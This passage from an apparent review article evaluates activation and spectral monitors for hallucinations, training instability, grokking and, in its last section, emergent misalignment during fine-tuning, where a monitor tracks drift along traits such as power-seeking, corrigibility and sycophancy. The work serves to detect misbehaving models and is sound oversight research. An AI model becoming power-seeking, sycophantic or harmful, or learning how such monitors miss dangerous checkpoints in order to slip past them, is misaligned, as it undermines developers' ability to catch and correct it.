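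*The Illusion of Progress* then used length as a detector. With GPT-4o-mini labels and a few worked examples in the prompt, EigenScore averaged 0.747 on Llama over three question sets, while the standard deviation of the sampled answers' lengths averaged 0.751. On Mistral, EigenScore averaged 0.694 and mean length 0.713. A length statistic narrowly beat EigenScore on both models, but not the same statistic.

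Answer length can predict errors elsewhere too. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only answer length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. But length did no better than guessing on narrow questions with uniformly short answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but length didn't account for every uncertainty score's performance in the study.

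Researchers can test whether a score merely reflects answer length by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that uses a model's internal states. The detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands, and 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, a group of only 31. Researchers can also check whether a score still correlates with length after accounting for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applied this check to a simple baseline, the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. The correlation almost disappeared on one question set, but on another it remained as strong as −0.18 for one model.

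### Scoring one finished text

The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues counts strong directions in the activations and needs only one text and one pass through the model. They tested it on FAVA, a collection of model outputs with annotated factual errors, and on summaries from RAGTruth, where a hallucination is a claim that the source document doesn't support. Detection rates are given at a false-alarm rate of about 5% per text.

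| Model | AUROC, FAVA | Detection rate, FAVA | AUROC, RAGTruth | Detection rate, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.629 | 13% | 0.573 | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 18% | 0.615 | 13% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.639 | 14% | 0.602 | 14% |

At this threshold, the monitor misses more than four in five hallucinated texts. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the published figures use whichever layer worked best for each model, although the method is supposed to choose the layer on validation data. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 330 texts for FAVA and 480 for RAGTruth, half of them containing hallucinations. At those sizes, picking the best of 32 independent layers would give a score unrelated to hallucination about 0.57 on FAVA and 0.55 on RAGTruth. Layer choice therefore can't explain the FAVA results, but the lowest RAGTruth result is only slightly above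 what layer choice alone could produce.

Length is a concern here too, because the count can't exceed the number of tokens. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or complex texts can raise the count. They suggest calibrating the monitor separately for different lengths, but leave results by length to future work.

They expect the D-Score to work only when the model internally represents that a claim is wrong. To test this, they asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, and kept only the hallucinated texts that the model had correctly identified. The AUROC on FAVA rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna, but did not improve for Llama-2. The D-Score may add the least on the texts where it works best, because asking the model had already identified those hallucinations.

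HIDE is a kernel monitor rather than a spectral one. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) propose that a model hallucinates when its internal representations of the prompt and the answer become detached. HIDE selects representative tokens from both, records their activations at one layer, and applies a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares a kernel matrix for the prompt tokens with one for the answer tokens. The score is high when similar prompt tokens are paired with similar answer tokens. With a characteristic kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two sets of activations are independent. HIDE raises an alarm when the score is low.

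Across six models and four question sets, HIDE's AUROC was on average 29% higher than that of the best competing method that needs only one answer. These gains are relative, so a 29% improvement on 0.55 would give 0.71. HIDE was also about 3% better than the best method that samples several answers, and took 51% less computing time. If these results hold up, HIDE is a more practical choice than EigenScore. However, HIDE needs a finished answer, and it may miss false answers that stay on topic, because these can still depend strongly on the prompt.

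### Following an answer as it grows

EigenTrack, the spectral monitor described earlier that learns from labelled examples, uses a sliding window of recent tokens, so it can produce a score while the model is still writing. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 for it on seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The way they produced the labelled examples makes these figures hard to interpret. For each passage, they gave the model one question that belonged to the passage and one unrelated question written by a separate language model. They treated answers to the matching question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and used another language model to check the answers.

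Every activation in an answer depends on the prompt, so the classifier could score well by learning to recognise questions that don't fit their passages, without detecting false statements. A better test would use only questions that fit their passages and compare the model's right answers with its wrong ones, but the published results don't include this comparison.

A second experiment adds to this doubt. Ettori and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to distinguish activations produced by ordinary web questions from those produced by legal ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.855 to 0.958 and was higher than for hallucination detection on every model. Spectral features can therefore clearly be used to tell what kind of prompt the model received. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, an untrained cosine-distance score did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.920 against EigenTrack's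 0.924.

The evidence on timing comes from an experiment in Ettori's thesis that limited how many tokens of the answer the classifier could use. For answers of up to 128 tokens, the AUROC starts near 0.5, rises fastest between 8 and 16 tokens, and levels off after about 32. Ettori concludes that EigenTrack can detect problems well before they appear in the text.

The curve shows that the classifier can work from part of an answer, but not that an alarm would come before the error. The researchers did not mark where each false statement began. If an answer opens with a false name, an alarm at token 32 comes after the error. They also set no alarm threshold for this experiment, so the false-alarm rate per answer and the lead time are unknown.

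The shape of the curve may partly reflect the window size. Ettori and colleagues recommend a window of 25 to 50 tokens, and the AUROC levels off at about the point where such a window first fills. The weak start doesn't rule out the mismatched-prompt explanation either. With one token, the activation matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its entropy is always zero and most of the spectral measurements contain no information, whatever the prompt.

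### The Fourier-based failure detector

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* is about an image classifier, not generated text. Its detector treats the activations at five points in the network as signals and computes each signal's Fourier frequencies, wavelet coefficients (which record patterns at several scales) and simple statistics such as the variance. A recurrent network trained on labelled mistakes combines these measurements.

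Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced detectors with AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so the second did no better than chance. Removing the Fourier features from the first detector raised its AUROC to 0.958. The paper cautions that the two versions trained for different numbers of epochs, but the result gives no reason to think the Fourier features helped. The spectral drift described earlier would have an AUROC of only about 0.54 by itself.

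The test itself may have problems. The classifier mistakes used to train the detector and those used to test it both come from the validation set, and the paper describes no split between them, so the detector may have been tested on some images it was trained on. The classifier's own confidence scored only 0.505 as a detector, which is surprising for a network with 94% accuracy, since such networks are usually less confident when they are wrong. The same method scored 0.519 on a smaller network.

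### How spectral scores rank against simpler ones

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. All labels come from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC of four of the detectors, averaged over four Llama and Qwen models. SAPLMA is a probe.

| Task | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
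| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool calls | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Lexical similarity uses the same sampled answers as EigenScore but compares only their words. EigenScore clearly beat it only on code, so access to activations usually gave no clear advantage. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did better than EigenScore on five of the eight kinds of task. The probe was best or tied for best among the four methods on everything except multilingual questions, though it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from each dataset.

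*OpenHalDet* may underrate EigenScore because it samples five answers instead of ten and, as noted earlier, takes activations from a different place. Chen and colleagues found that using fewer answers, averaging over tokens and using the last layer all lowered the AUROC. The benchmark may also contain a copying error, because perplexity and another method have identical figures for one Qwen model on four kinds of task. The four detectors' overall averages still rank in the same order when only the two Llama models are counted.

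Tool calls are the closest thing to actions in this benchmark. A model writes out a tool call before any software runs it, so a score computed after the text is written can still come before any harm. Late scores are therefore more useful for tool calls than for a robot's continuous movements, as in the OpenVLA study. But EigenScore's AUROC of 0.64 is weak, and the operator would have to wait for the model to sample several calls.

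### Errors that look normal

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In the ten-answer example, identical answers score −5.99 whether they are right or wrong, so no EigenScore threshold can separate the two cases.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They called a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

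Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models and two question sets. They did not test EigenScore, but they did test semantic entropy, which relies on the same kind of disagreement. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
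| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy often scores below 0.5 because these errors by definition involve no disagreement, while some correct answers vary. It therefore tends to rate the errors as safer than the correct answers.

Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem. They suspected that extreme activations make a model overconfident, so while the model was answering, they limited each coordinate to the range between the lowest 0.2% and highest 0.2% of its recent values. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by about one percentage point, but they did not report results for self-consistent errors separately.

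The probe's results show that a model's activations contain some information about these errors, even when its answers never vary. Other models often don't share the error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The improvement requires labelled errors and running a second model on every answer.

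## Can a spectrum warn that a training run will fail or suddenly generalise?

An engineer who knows that a training run is about to fail can stop it, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. Engineers would also like to predict grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones only much later. Several studies report spectral changes before one of these events, but most compare too few runs to measure how often the same changes appear when neither event follows.

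### Spikes, explosions and the usual alarm

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Many spikes fade without intervention, but in a loss explosion the loss does not come back down. The engineers who trained the open language model in *K2-V2* (2025) returned to an earlier checkpoint only for wide, malignant spikes. Returning to an earlier checkpoint because of an alarm discards good training if the spike would have faded.

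Engineers usually monitor the gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient behind each weight update. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that this norm gives little warning because it rises so close to the spike that the rise may be part of the spike. Spikes can also occur well into training. The vast majority of spikes in *K2-V2* fell in the first 40% of training, but only 52% did in a comparable 32-billion-parameter model from the newer family.

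*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of loss spikes in large runs as an open problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the trigger of a spike from the instability that makes a model susceptible to it. A monitor is likely to warn well in advance only if it detects the instability, because a trigger may occur at any step.

### Spectral Alignment

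*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, from October 2025, proposes a signal that combines activations with weights. A layer multiplies each input by a weight matrix, which stretches some input directions more than others. The matrix's top singular vector, u₁, is the direction it stretches most. The Spectral Alignment of an input h is the cosine of the angle between h and u₁:

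SA = (h · u₁) / (‖h‖ ‖u₁‖)

The monitor computes the distribution of this alignment across a batch of inputs. Suppose four inputs have alignments of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The average is 0, and the layer responds to the inputs in different ways. If the alignments are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, all four inputs push the layer the same way. Only the one-sidedness matters, not whether the alignments are positive or negative, because reversing both u₁ and its matching output vector leaves the matrix unchanged.

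One-sided inputs can make the weights grow. A training step with learning rate η changes the matrix's spectral norm by roughly

−η Σ (hᵢ · u₁)(gᵢ · v₁)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for input i, and v₁ is the output direction that matches u₁. When inputs fall on both sides of zero, the terms tend to cancel. When nearly all inputs fall on one side and their gradients agree too, the terms add up and the norm can grow step after step. Larger weights produce larger activations and gradients, until the loss explodes.

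The paper proves that the norm grows, but only for a simple network without attention, and only when inputs point almost exactly along u₁. The warnings appeared at an alignment of about −0.2, where the part of an input perpendicular to u₁ is about five times as large as the part along it. The proof doesn't cover those conditions, so the evidence for the monitor comes from the paper's experiments.

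### Two failures and two stable runs

The researchers made two small language models fail on purpose and compared each with a stable run.

| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Rounding errors in Flash Attention, a fast way to compute attention | Learning rate five times that of the stable run |
| Matrix watched | Attention keys, layer 2 | Feed-forward gate, layer 10 |
| Average alignment about −0.2 | By step 6,671 | By step 76 |
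| Loss explosion | Around step 11,000 | Around step 647 |
| Lead time | About 4,300 steps | About 570 steps |

In the stable runs, the average stayed near zero. An average of −0.2 is also far from what chance would produce, since the cosine between two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.04. The GPT-2 warning came 2.3 billion training tokens before the explosion, leaving ample time to intervene.

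The GPT-2 warning came about 1,300 steps before the spectral norm of the same layer looked abnormal, at around step 8,000. The paper describes the warning as thousands of steps earlier than signals such as the spectral norm, which suggests a larger advantage over simpler signals than this.

The researchers also used the spectral norm to choose which layer to examine. An engineer during a run would not know where the failure will start and would have to watch dozens of matrices, any of which might become one-sided for a harmless reason. For example, activations often have a non-zero mean, and if a matrix's top singular vector lines up with that mean, most inputs will fall on the same side even in a healthy layer.

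The two runs in the Qwen comparison also had different learning rates, so the shift at step 76 may show only that the learning rate was high. Testing this would take several runs at high learning rates, including some that don't fail.

With only two stable runs, the false-alarm rate is almost unknown. By the formula for zero events in n trials, no false alarms in two runs is compatible with a rate of up to 78% per run, and detecting both of two failures is compatible with missing up to 78% of failures. The researchers also judged the distributions by eye and did not propose a numerical threshold.

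### Why older measures have no common threshold

As the first section noted, no single threshold for the spectral norm worked in both experiments. Other measures had similar problems.

| Measure | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the weights | About 9 in both runs | Stable run: 437 falling to 433. Failing run: about 400, then a sharp drop just before failure |
| Spectral norm of the gradient | Fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the instability developed | About 0.01 in both runs |
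| Largest activation | 20 was normal | 20 signalled failure |

A stable-rank threshold of 300 would catch the drop in Qwen, but it would also trigger false alarms throughout the healthy GPT-2 run. This comparison is a little unfair, because the normal stable rank of an attention matrix need not match that of a feed-forward matrix. Comparing each matrix with its own earlier values would be a better test. Spectral Alignment has the practical advantage of a fixed scale from −1 to 1, although two models are not enough to establish that zero is always the healthy value.

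Other evidence suggests that stable rank deserves more attention. In *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the stable rank of the early layers' weights in a 5-million-parameter model fell sharply before the gradients exploded. If a weight matrix's Frobenius norm stays fixed, a fall in stable rank from 400 to 100 doubles its spectral norm, so the layer can amplify small changes more.

The second factor is alignment between layers. Suppose each of L layers can amplify a small change by at least M, and the strongest output direction of each layer has a cosine of at least a with the strongest input direction of the next. Ren and colleagues prove that the whole network can then amplify a change by at least (aM)^L/a. With 12 layers and M = 1.5, raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 raises this bound from 0.06 to 11.

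They then tested a correction that restores stable rank by making all the non-zero singular values of selected weight matrices equal, typically every 100 steps. In four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, training exploded without the correction but not with it. This is good evidence that low stable rank contributes to these failures, but weaker evidence that it can give early warning, because the sharp fall in stable rank and the start of explosive gradient growth both came around step 20,000.

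### Monitors designed for one fault

A developer who knows how a run is likely to fail can design a monitor for that failure. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, did this for rounding errors in Flash Attention. These errors are biased, so they keep pushing the weights in the same few directions. Over n samples, the biased part grows in proportion to n, while random variation grows only in proportion to √n, so after 10,000 samples the biased part has grown 10,000-fold and the random variation 100-fold.

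Recent changes to the weights should therefore become concentrated in a few directions, even while the weights themselves, which still consist mostly of their starting values, look normal. The monitor works as follows:

1. Record the attention layer's query and key matrices, W_q and W_k.
2. Multiply them to get W_q W_kᵀ, which determines how strongly tokens attend to one another.
3. Subtract the same product from 500 steps earlier.
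4. Compute the effective rank of the difference.
5. Compare the result with a healthy run at the same step.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. To imitate the fault, they removed fraction bits from numbers in the attention calculation. With no fraction bits left, 1.9 becomes 1 and 3.5 becomes 2, so every error is towards zero. The table uses a close approximation of the difference in step 3.

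| Fraction bits kept | Effective rank compared with the healthy run | Loss starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% lower at step 15,000 | Around step 19,000 |
| 1 | 26% lower at step 35,000 | Around step 36,000 |
| 2 | 10% lower at step 35,000 | No rise reported |

At step 15,000 of the most damaged run, the loss and gradient norm were still falling and benchmark accuracy was still improving. The stable rank of the recent weight changes was 51% of its healthy value, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was 96% of its healthy value. The fault was therefore visible in the spectrum about 4,000 steps before it was visible in the loss, and it was much easier to see in the weight changes than in the weights.

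The difficulty is step 5. Huang and colleagues could compare the faulty run with an otherwise identical run without the fault, but a company training a large model normally has no such run for comparison. A low effective rank is then ambiguous, because healthy updates can also lie in a few directions. The mildest fault lowered the effective rank by 10%, not much less than the 13% seen before the first failure, with no reported rise in loss. A threshold sensitive enough to give early warning might therefore lead engineers to stop runs that would have finished, although they would probably still want to know about the rounding errors.

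Huang and colleagues also designed a monitor for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It tracks the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, a non-spectral measure that is low when one expert dominates. At high learning rates the entropy fell early, and at the highest rate it stayed low even with a loss term that encourages balanced use of the experts.

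Using both monitors can help locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the most damaged attention run, router entropy differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6%. By contrast, removing the balancing term at two learning rates changed router entropy by about 16% and the attention measure by less than 2%.

Router entropy has no common threshold either. Across released models, its average ranged from 49% to 94% of the maximum. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes experts that stopped working while statistics on the router's token assignments still looked healthy. It also describes activations that blew up in only a few experts. Its engineers used internal measurements to find such problems early and finished the full training run with one isolated loss spike.

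### An entropy threshold for grokking

In a study from April 2026, Truong and colleagues tested whether spectral entropy can predict grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of all possible pairs of numbers to add each pair and give the remainder after division by 97. The model learned its training pairs within about 500 steps, but it took an average of 14,360 steps over ten random seeds to reach 99% accuracy on new pairs.

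The researchers computed the normalised entropy of the activations for 512 fixed inputs every 200 steps. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. They report that it crossed 0.609 before grokking in every run, by an average of 1,020 steps.

That claim combines two different rules. The value 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so the researchers could calculate it only after the models had generalised. As a threshold, it will be late for many runs, because the paper describes a steady decline in entropy and some models grok before it falls to 0.609. Entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 over the ten seeds. In five further runs, it was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so three of the five models generalised before reaching the threshold.

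The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule, which raises an alarm when entropy drops by more than 0.05 over five checks, or 1,000 steps. The average decline before grokking was about 0.012 per 1,000 steps, so this rule detects a sharp acceleration. It raised an alarm before grokking in all ten runs.

On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the alarm fired before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues explain that these models grokked after 4,380 steps on average, too soon for a 1,000-step window. This explanation is plausible, but it means a developer has to match the window to the speed of learning before knowing when grokking will happen. The average entropy at grokking was also higher than on the addition task, at 0.655, so the threshold from that task would usually have triggered the alarm too late.

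All twenty of these runs grokked, so they provide no estimate of how often either rule would fire in a run that never does.

### Forecasting the remaining time

Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps left until grokking:

steps left = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70 the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps, and at 0.65 in about 1,300. It explains roughly half the variation in the remaining time, and its 95% prediction interval is about 6,000 steps either way. A forecast of 4,700 steps is therefore compatible with grokking at any time in the next 10,700 steps.

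The 4.1% average error in the paper's abstract comes from forecasts made one step before grokking, when predicting that it would happen immediately would be almost exactly right.

They also report 12,370 steps of advance warning, counted from when the forecast first came within 20% of the true grokking step. Nobody could have recognised that moment during the run, because the true step was still unknown. On average, the forecast reached that accuracy around step 2,000, when entropy had barely started to fall, so much of its apparent skill may reflect how long these models usually take to grok. They compared seven predictors, including the size of the weights and the rate at which entropy changes, but not elapsed training time.

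### A network whose entropy fell but never generalised

The clearest false alarm comes from the same study. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task grokked at step 1,600.

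Entropy does not show which directions hold the variance. Transformers solve this kind of addition using repeating wave patterns, and Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main activation directions matched such waves. On the original task, the match rose from 0.12 to about 0.62 on average by the time of grokking. In the perceptron it never exceeded about 0.05. This measurement could distinguish the two kinds of collapse, but only after a developer had worked out what the solution looks like.

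### What the intervention establishes

To test whether falling entropy causes grokking, the researchers replaced each activation during training with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of another example's activation.

| Training | Models that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed activations | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed activations, with the size of the weights matched to normal runs | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

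The first delay is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the second is much more so (p = 0.00005). Together they show that disturbing the activations slows grokking and that a change in the overall size of the weights does not explain the delay.

The mixing experiments do not isolate entropy as the cause of the delay in grokking. When the two examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Each direction keeps its share of the total, so the mixing itself leaves normalised entropy unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing how the model learns, and the extra noise could delay grokking by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on the gradients or the optimiser could also contribute.

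The experiment also conflicts with their view that entropy collapse is necessary for grokking. They report that mixing kept entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all ten models in the first test generalised. If both statements are right, a network can grok without crossing the threshold.

### Weight updates and activation tails

Two other 2026 studies look for predictive spectra in larger models. Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* examines recent weight updates, and Liu, Paquette and Sous's *Spectral Lens* examines activations in language models.

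| | Xu | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Gap between eigenvalues of recent weight updates | How quickly the smaller activation eigenvalues decline |
| What it should predict | Grokking and changes in loss | Which batch size needs the fewest training tokens |
| Scale | About 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters for grokking, and two language models named 51M and 124M | 12 to 48 layers, up to 3.57 billion parameters |
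| Runs | 24 with weight decay and 24 without, plus the language models | Up to six batch sizes per 12-layer design and four per 36-layer design |

Xu stacks a few consecutive updates, usually ten, as rows of a matrix and tracks the gap between its second and third eigenvalues. By the time of grokking, this gap had shrunk about 40-fold on average in 12 arithmetic runs. The average reduction was 33-fold in three runs on matching brackets and 43-fold in three runs on translating commands into actions.

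In Xu's paper, grokking occurred in all 24 runs with weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, and in 1 of 24 without it. These headline figures don't measure how often an alarm would be right or wrong. Weight decay affects the updates directly, so a spectral measure could separate the two groups just by detecting that setting. The gap also shrank, though more gradually, in the bracket and command runs that never grokked. An alarm would therefore have to distinguish a sudden fall from a slow one, and Xu does not test a threshold for that.

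Xu also reports a 100% hit rate with no false positives for a different gap, between the top two singular values of an attention weight matrix. At grokking, the ratio of these values was still only between 1.02 and 1.19. The gap became large only afterwards, so it can confirm that grokking has happened but would not have predicted it.

The timing was no better in the language models, where the gap gave no earlier warning than the loss. In the 51M model, the loss changed about five measurements, or roughly 600 steps, before the gap did. In the 124M model, the two changed at the same time.

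Liu and colleagues make a narrower prediction at a much larger scale. They use an exponent α, measured early in training, to rank runs that differ in batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. To find α, they sort the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a curve in which the eigenvalue at rank j is proportional to j^(−α). The 200th eigenvalue is half the size of the 100th when α is 1, and 71% of its size when α is 0.5.

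Runs with a smaller α, and so a flatter tail, generally needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss. Within each model design, the rank correlation between α and the number of tokens averaged 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones, where 1 means both rank the runs identically. The rankings are short, and with four batch sizes a random order would match perfectly one time in 24, so agreement across several designs is more convincing than any single result.

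The measurement also depends on which ranks and which layer a developer chooses. Liu and colleagues use ranks 100 to 200 in 12-layer models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in the 48-layer model. In the 36-layer models, the deepest layer they recorded gave the strongest relationship, while early and middle layers gave weak or reversed ones.

A developer could train briefly with several batch sizes and use the method to choose among them. This is worthwhile only if the method chooses sufficiently better than a comparison of the losses at the same early point. The method offers no absolute threshold for judging a single run. The study measures how efficiently models reach a target loss, so it provides no evidence that activation tails can predict a loss explosion.

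## Can a monitor warn that fine-tuning is making a model harmful?

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful while the training loss falls as intended. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, for example, may start giving dangerous answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The loss measures only how well the model imitates the new data, so it is a poor indicator of this change. Testing behaviour at every checkpoint takes a lot of time and compute, because the model must write many answers and a second model must grade them.

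An activation monitor that takes little compute would help here even if it detected harm only once it had appeared. A model being fine-tuned usually has no users yet, so an engineer who finds that a checkpoint is harmful can return to the previous one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that this often sacrifices little task performance. It describes 40-step runs that taught models to write insecure code, with a checkpoint every 5 steps. The last safe checkpoint typically came between steps 8 and 24, when the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of task performance.

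### Tracking seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor for this purpose on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The monitor works as follows:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
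2. For each trait, give the original model instructions that express it and instructions that contradict it, each followed by the same 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations at one middle layer is the trait's direction.
3. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average their activations.
4. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start. This gives seven numbers, the drift.
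5. Feed the drift to a regressor that predicts the share of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on 48 earlier fine-tuning runs. They had measured misbehaviour at every checkpoint of those runs with 72 open-ended questions, using GPT-4o to grade the answers. The monitor is therefore supervised, and the study includes spectral scores mainly as alternatives to compare it with.

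The test used 36 new runs on three datasets not used to train the regressor: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of those (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous, far more than most developers would expect. If only one in 100 were dangerous, about a third of alarms would be real at the same error rates. The harmless runs were also easy to classify, because all 12 used the number sequences, which barely changed the activations. Seeing no false alarms in 12 runs is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

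The false-alarm rate also depends on the regressor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. A developer could easily have chosen it, because it had a higher AUROC than the random forest in cross-validation on the earlier runs (0.916 against 0.889).

### An alarm at the same checkpoint

In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor usually fired when the behaviour appeared, not before.

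| First alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the behaviour crossed 6% | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After it crossed | 4 |

The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a full behavioural test, rather than relying on it for consistent advance warning.

All five false alarms came in runs that later turned dangerous. Each checkpoint by which an alarm was early counts as one false alarm. Three Llama runs on financial advice triggered the alarm one checkpoint early, and one Qwen run triggered it two checkpoints early. The four misses are the four alarms that came late, each by one checkpoint. All nine errors therefore fall within 20 steps of the crossing.

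Even those small leads are uncertain because the crossing is hard to date. With 72 answers and a true misalignment rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so chance alone could move the crossing by a checkpoint or more.

The lack of lead time is unsurprising because the regressor was trained to predict misbehaviour at the same checkpoint, so a perfect regressor would fire exactly at the crossing. A developer who wanted advance warning could train it to predict the misbehaviour rate 20 steps later, but that would work only if, when it made the prediction, the drift already differed between runs that turn dangerous and runs that don't.

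### Why one spectral number is not enough

Nghiem and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the drift at the end of the 48 earlier runs. The first component accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along it mostly corresponds to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, so it looks as if it could be used directly as a danger score.

The first component's 78.6% share comes partly from overlap between the seven trait directions. When the researchers replaced each drift with a random one of the same size, the 95th percentile of that share was still 54.5%. The observed share is well above that, so the shared direction is real, but it is less unusual than 78.6% suggests.

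A component can also explain a large share of the variation and still be a poor measure of harm. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same position on the first component, about 0.49, but the run trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the run trained on misinformation gave 29.2%. No threshold on that component can flag one and pass the other. The runs differed in the other six dimensions, which a monitor using only the first component would miss.

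| What the regressor receives | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| First principal component of those drifts | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the whole activation drift (its norm) | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
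| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Using seven numbers instead of one doesn't explain the improvement. A monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven directions for harmless qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

However, the case for hand-picked traits over principal components is weaker than it appears from the table. The table's figures for the components come from a linear regressor. With the same regressor, the traits had a lower AUROC than the components (0.936 versus 0.957) and flagged 21.1% of safe checkpoints. The traits were clearly better only with the tree-based regressors, which did badly on the components.

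Measuring how far a model's weights move has a similar problem. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes a "drift paradox", in which fine-tuned models whose weights have moved equally far can differ greatly in how well they keep their broader abilities.

### Same prompts, harmless answers

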